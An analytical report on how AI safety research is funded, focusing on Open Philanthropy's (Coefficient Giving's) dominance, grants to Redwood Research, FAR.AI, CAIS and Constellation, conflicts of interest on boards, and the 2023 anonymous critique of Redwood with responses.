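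The sources of that income are harder to trace. Grantable lists about $2.3 million in payments for 2024, including $1.05 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $360,869 from Georgetown University and $333,333 from the OpenAI Foundation. Jaan Tallinn gave about $1 million through SFF, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*. Roughly two-thirds of the year's revenue has no named source. Much of it may have come from individuals, who do not file public lists of their direct donations. CAIS clearly replaced Open Philanthropy's funding, but the new money may have come from a few wealthy donors or from many smaller ones.

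Redwood's spending fell from $12.59 million in 2023 to $2.92 million in 2024, partly because Constellation had left and partly because several researchers had gone during 2023. Redwood had almost no income in 2024, but because it had received large grants early, it ended the year with $6.5 million in net assets, equal to more than two years of spending at the new rate.

### FAR.AI's "diverse group" of funders

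In January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry group of AI developers. It does not give an amount for any of them.

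FAR.AI's list of funders is diverse, but the large majority of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which granted it $28.675 million in September 2025. If the total was just over $30 million, that grant was about 95% of it. Even if FAR.AI had raised $35 million, the share would be 82%.

The grant averages about $9.6 million a year over three years, more than the $8.6 million FAR.AI spent in 2024. FAR.AI plans to double its research staff with the new money, so it will need a renewal of similar size, or several new large donors, by about 2028. The announcement presents diversified funding as a way for FAR.AI to withstand changes in the funding environment, but that diversification would offer little protection if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

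FAR.AI's consulting policy, in *We are committed to transparency*, limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, or charities acting for them, to 10% of its yearly total. The policy sets no such limit for philanthropic funders. This difference makes sense if the main worry is pressure from companies whose models FAR.AI tests, but a research group can also hesitate to contradict a donor that pays most of its salaries.

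### The share of the whole field

Open Philanthropy's share of all philanthropic funding for AI safety is much less certain than its share of any one organization's income. The AI Safety Funder Bulletin's estimate of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 covers only public grants. Other donors' giving is even harder to total reliably, because individuals don't have to disclose their gifts and donor-advised funds conceal who gave the money. Regranted money can also be counted twice, for example once as a grant to FAR.AI and again as a grant from it.

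By this estimate, other donors together would have had to give more than $400 million in 2025 for Coefficient Giving to have supplied less than half of the field's philanthropy. That is over ten times the Audacious Project's award to METR and RAND. If Coefficient Giving gives about $1 billion in 2026, as forecast, other donors would have to give more than that to supply over half, and Coefficient Giving's share will grow unless they also increase their giving two and a half times.

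## What insiders and critics say the funding did

Open Philanthropy paid for a large shared office in Berkeley, where its staff worked next to people it funded, and two of its senior employees served on Redwood's board. Official pages confirm these ties. The claim that they led to poor grants comes mainly from an anonymous 2023 critique, and Redwood conceded part of it.

### The office in Berkeley

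Redwood Research created Constellation, a shared office, so that organizations concerned with the long-run future could share knowledge and work together. In an early hiring post, Redwood said that people from ARC, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy often worked there. By 2023 the office covered about 30,000 square feet and served roughly 20 organizations, and people from OpenAI worked there too.

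In a 2023 comment for Redwood Research, Nate Thomas said that Constellation accounted for about a third of the roughly $20 million Redwood had received. The grant records do not show this split. Adding that third to Constellation's own grants brings its total to nearly $30 million through 2025 and leaves less than $19 million for Redwood's other work. On these figures, Constellation's office and programs received more of Open Philanthropy's money than the research group that started them.

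Some of the benefit went to organizations that Open Philanthropy didn't fund directly. Its grants to Redwood helped provide ARC Evals, which later became METR, with some of its first office space and staff. A member of ARC Evals, who said she was socially close to Redwood, wrote in 2023 that having desks at Constellation had been very useful while the team was getting started. Redwood's training programs were also the team's largest source of recruits, supplying three employees and two people on trial.

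Constellation has since grown to occupy seven floors and house more than 25 organizations, and it also hosts funders and people from AI companies and government. Its flagship program is Astra, a five-month fellowship that pays $8,400 a month. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 34 mentors in strategy and governance for the 2026 round, and 13 of them work at Coefficient Giving. The next largest group is five mentors from the Safe AI Forum. Of the 11 technical mentors, five are from Redwood and none are from Coefficient Giving.

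Mentoring gives grantmakers months of contact with people who may later apply for money. They probably learn more that way than from a written application, but mentoring favors people who are already part of the community.

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at places including Redwood, METR, the large AI companies and government institutes in the US and Britain. That figure has no comparison group. Astra looks for people who want such jobs, and many of its fellows might have found one without the program. Individual cases are more informative. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and a scenario they started there became AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress. They later co-founded the AI Futures Project, and four of its people now mentor Astra fellows.

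### People on both sides of a grant

Redwood's early board had three members. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Christiano ran ARC, which Open Philanthropy also later funded, and Thomas ran Redwood. Such a board knows the work well, but none of the three came from outside this small circle of funder and recipients.

Ajeya Cotra was even closer to the grants. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* profile lists her as a board member who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety research, Redwood's field. She may well have stepped aside from decisions about Redwood, an option under Coefficient Giving's current rules. The rules Open Philanthropy followed in 2021 and 2022 do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what it required of her or Karnofsky.

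After Constellation separated from Redwood, Thomas was still Redwood's board chair while he ran Constellation, according to Redwood Research.

Cotra has since moved to METR, which lists her among its technical staff. Ryan Greenblatt, who appears on Astra's list as a mentor from Redwood, is there too. Jasmine Dhaliwal, Open Philanthropy's chief of staff in 2023, also went on to METR. Such moves are common in a small field and don't prove that anyone traded a grant for a job. Open Philanthropy has published no grant to METR, which makes such a trade seem unlikely here.

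Karnofsky was for a time an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* profile discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest because METR tests both companies' models. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. The profile is not evidence that Karnofsky influenced a test result.

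He gave a related reason for leaving Open Philanthropy to join the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He had little to do with grantmaking by then, but people still associated him with it, and he thought his marriage added to the confusion. He also wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy, though he planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He did not say that a conflict had affected any grant.

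### The anonymous critique of Redwood

In March 2023 a group signing as "Omega" published a long critique of Redwood. The group included a senior and a junior AI safety researcher, along with others who had spent time in the Bay Area community. They wrote that using their names would be professionally unwise. Their caution is what one would expect if a dominant funder and its grantees had a lot of power over careers, but their anonymity prevents readers from checking what they stood to gain. They admitted that they might be biased. Some of their evidence came from private conversations and from unpublished research that few readers could see. They sent Redwood a draft before publishing and corrected the text when commenters found mistakes.

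The critics' main complaint about the funding was that Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $20 million in two years, though the group had little track record beyond its founders' reputations. They thought Redwood's research was useful but too little for the money. Redwood listed six research projects, and major conferences had accepted two papers. The critics thought the best of this work was no more impressive than a paper by two independent researchers or another by two doctoral students.

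The critics also compared Redwood with Russell's center at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year from all its funders. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much, and did not think Redwood produced 3.5 times as much research. That ratio is misleading because it counts the money for Constellation as part of Redwood's funding. By the critics' estimate, Redwood had about $6.6 million a year for its internal operations and research, or 2.2 times the center's funding.

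Pay explains much of the remaining difference. The critics estimated that a junior or mid-level engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while a doctoral student at Berkeley earned $40,000 to $50,000. They acknowledged that Redwood had about as many researchers as the part of the center that worked on catastrophic risk. So the comparison is partly about whether a funder should pay for professional staff or students, and it is weaker evidence of waste than the headline ratio suggests.

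The critics also argued that Redwood's closeness to its main funder left it with little reason to write up results for outside evaluators. Research groups usually have to publish to convince funders that their work is good, but Redwood's main funder had a seat on its board and staff in the same building, so it could learn about the work without reading a paper. Much of Redwood's research stayed private or appeared only on a specialist forum that few machine learning researchers read.

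The access is well documented, but its effect on publishing is an inference. The critics themselves offered other possible reasons why Redwood published little. Redwood meant much of the research to guide its own next steps, and some of its leaders reportedly worried that weak papers could do harm. The critics still thought Redwood should have written up its work, since they estimated that this takes only 10–20% of a project's total time. They have a good point, because when a funder relies on private knowledge and the recipient publishes little, nobody else can tell whether the funder's judgment is sound.

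The critics suggested that poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain the large grants. They cited the board seat, the shared office and personal ties between unnamed people at the two organizations. They did not identify any decision that those ties changed.

### What Redwood and others replied

Thomas, replying for Redwood Research, accepted much of the criticism. He said that output was too low and that Redwood's most important mistake was to grow too quickly. Karnofsky and Cotra had raised concerns about the growth several times, and he now thought he had been wrong to go ahead with it.

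Open Philanthropy's people were close enough to Redwood to see the problem and warned Redwood about it, which complicates the charge about conflicts. But Open Philanthropy's August 2022 grant also helped pay for the larger organization. Thomas did not say whether the warnings came before or after that grant.

He disagreed with the critics about the research. He thought Redwood's most significant work was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network is computing, rather than the paper they had praised. Another commenter pointed out that his reply did not address the conflicts of interest.

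Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, defended its most visible failure. Redwood had tried to train a language model to continue stories without ever having anyone get hurt, and fell well short. The critics called the failure unsurprising after almost a decade of failed work on similar problems. Steinhardt answered that people can say this about any ambitious project once it fails, and that others had advised him against many of his own most successful projects.

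Steinhardt, who had a stake in the project as an adviser, thought the problem was worth attempting and blamed the execution. In his view, Redwood spent several months on an approach that it should have dropped after one or two. The critics agreed that the choice of problem was not the mistake.

Another commenter pointed out that cheap research by a few talented people does not show that $20 million spent elsewhere would have bought more of it. In response, the critics estimated that Redwood could have done the same work for $4 million to $8 million over two years, but they did not justify a saving that large. The only waste they quantified was the 25–30% of spending that went to expanding projects too early, and removing it would have cut $14 million in research funding to about $10 million.

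The critics also named CAIS, FAR.AI and two academic groups as places that could use more money. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, doubted that Redwood's money would otherwise have gone to these groups. He thought Open Philanthropy lacked people who could evaluate grants, not money. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also used evaluators' time, probably more than most recipients. He was glad Redwood existed, but he thought Open Philanthropy was biased against academics and had failed to fund several obvious candidates.

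An Open Philanthropy employee who had recently taken over much of its technical AI safety grantmaking acknowledged that, by spring 2023, they had still not contacted some of the promising academics Steinhardt had recommended in November and December 2022. The employee had been busy with applications from groups that had lost FTX money. They were also somewhat skeptical of academia, and said that their disagreement with Steinhardt about the value of academic research had probably made his list a lower priority. The months-long delay is an example of how one employee's workload and views can hold up researchers in a field that relies on one funder.

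One reader defended the board seat by comparing Open Philanthropy with venture capital firms, which often sit on the boards of companies they fund. FTX's investors had drawn criticism for not doing so. The comparison is reasonable with respect to oversight, but an investor eventually learns from sales or a share price whether a company is doing well. A grantmaker has no such test, so it may take much longer to notice if its board member becomes too fond of the organization.

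The critics also judged Redwood early. The six projects it listed in 2023 did not include AI control, the work it is now best known for. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood had investigated a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's agents, and that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is larger than all of Open Philanthropy's published grants to Redwood from 2021 to 2023 combined.

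That grant shows that Redwood's main funder still believes in Redwood, but the grant isn't an independent assessment. The investigation is better evidence that Redwood has become useful, though it can't show whether the early grants were good value.

### The argument over one dominant funder

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog 2024) that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined particular grants were wrong. He said his colleagues often liked a project but thought another funder would suit it better. They advised more than 20 other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the preceding year, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He hoped several funders of Good Ventures' size would eventually support work on AI risk.

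Muehlhauser also thought some organizations could do more good without Open Philanthropy's money, because other funders lacked its ties to particular grantees and AI companies. This may help explain the low figures for ARC and METR. In the discussion that followed, one critic recalled that ARC had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would consider doing so again. If the critic is right, METR, which grew out of ARC, may have avoided the money for a similar reason, but it has not said so.

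The same critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied. The critic put Good Ventures' giving at about $600 million a year. Other donors gave $100 million or more in 2024, which would make Good Ventures' share around 86%. The critic wanted to exclude grants that other donors would have made anyway, which would raise the share, but nobody can reliably measure how much of the giving that was. Either way, an applicant whom Good Ventures turned down had far less money to compete for.

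The donor's influence is clearest in policy work. Oliver Habryka, who said his organization Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support, claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center. He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement in Democratic politics. Muehlhauser called the claim exaggerated but confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He said that his team recommended such projects to other donors and that the real shortage was of good proposals. Good Ventures later became open to a wider range of these projects.

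This affected policy groups more than the Berkeley research organizations, but it may help explain why funding partners almost never refuse a grant. If staff know what Good Ventures does not want to fund, they can leave it out of their recommendations.

Critics and staff also disagreed about whether recipients could speak freely. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. His critic accepted that Open Philanthropy tolerated criticism, but his best guess was that Good Ventures and Moskovitz would be less forgiving. He gave no example of a recipient who had lost money because of criticism.

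In an essay carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more broadly that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways to do good, had badly misjudged how soon advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. In his view, those mistaken beliefs "were in control of funding". His main example was Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world. He presented this history as his own belief and asked others to check it.

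The grants only partly fit Yudkowsky's account. Muehlhauser wrote that he had personally believed since 2010 that superintelligence would probably kill or severely disempower everyone if anyone built it under something close to current conditions. He added that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view. Redwood's work on AI control also reflects a fear of deceptive AI systems. Open Philanthropy may have funded too little of the work Yudkowsky wanted, but it did not keep money from people who shared his basic fear.

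New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Stan puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. That money would bring its own conflict of interest, because groups such as Redwood and METR, which investigate AI companies, could end up relying on donors whose wealth rises and falls with those companies' share prices.
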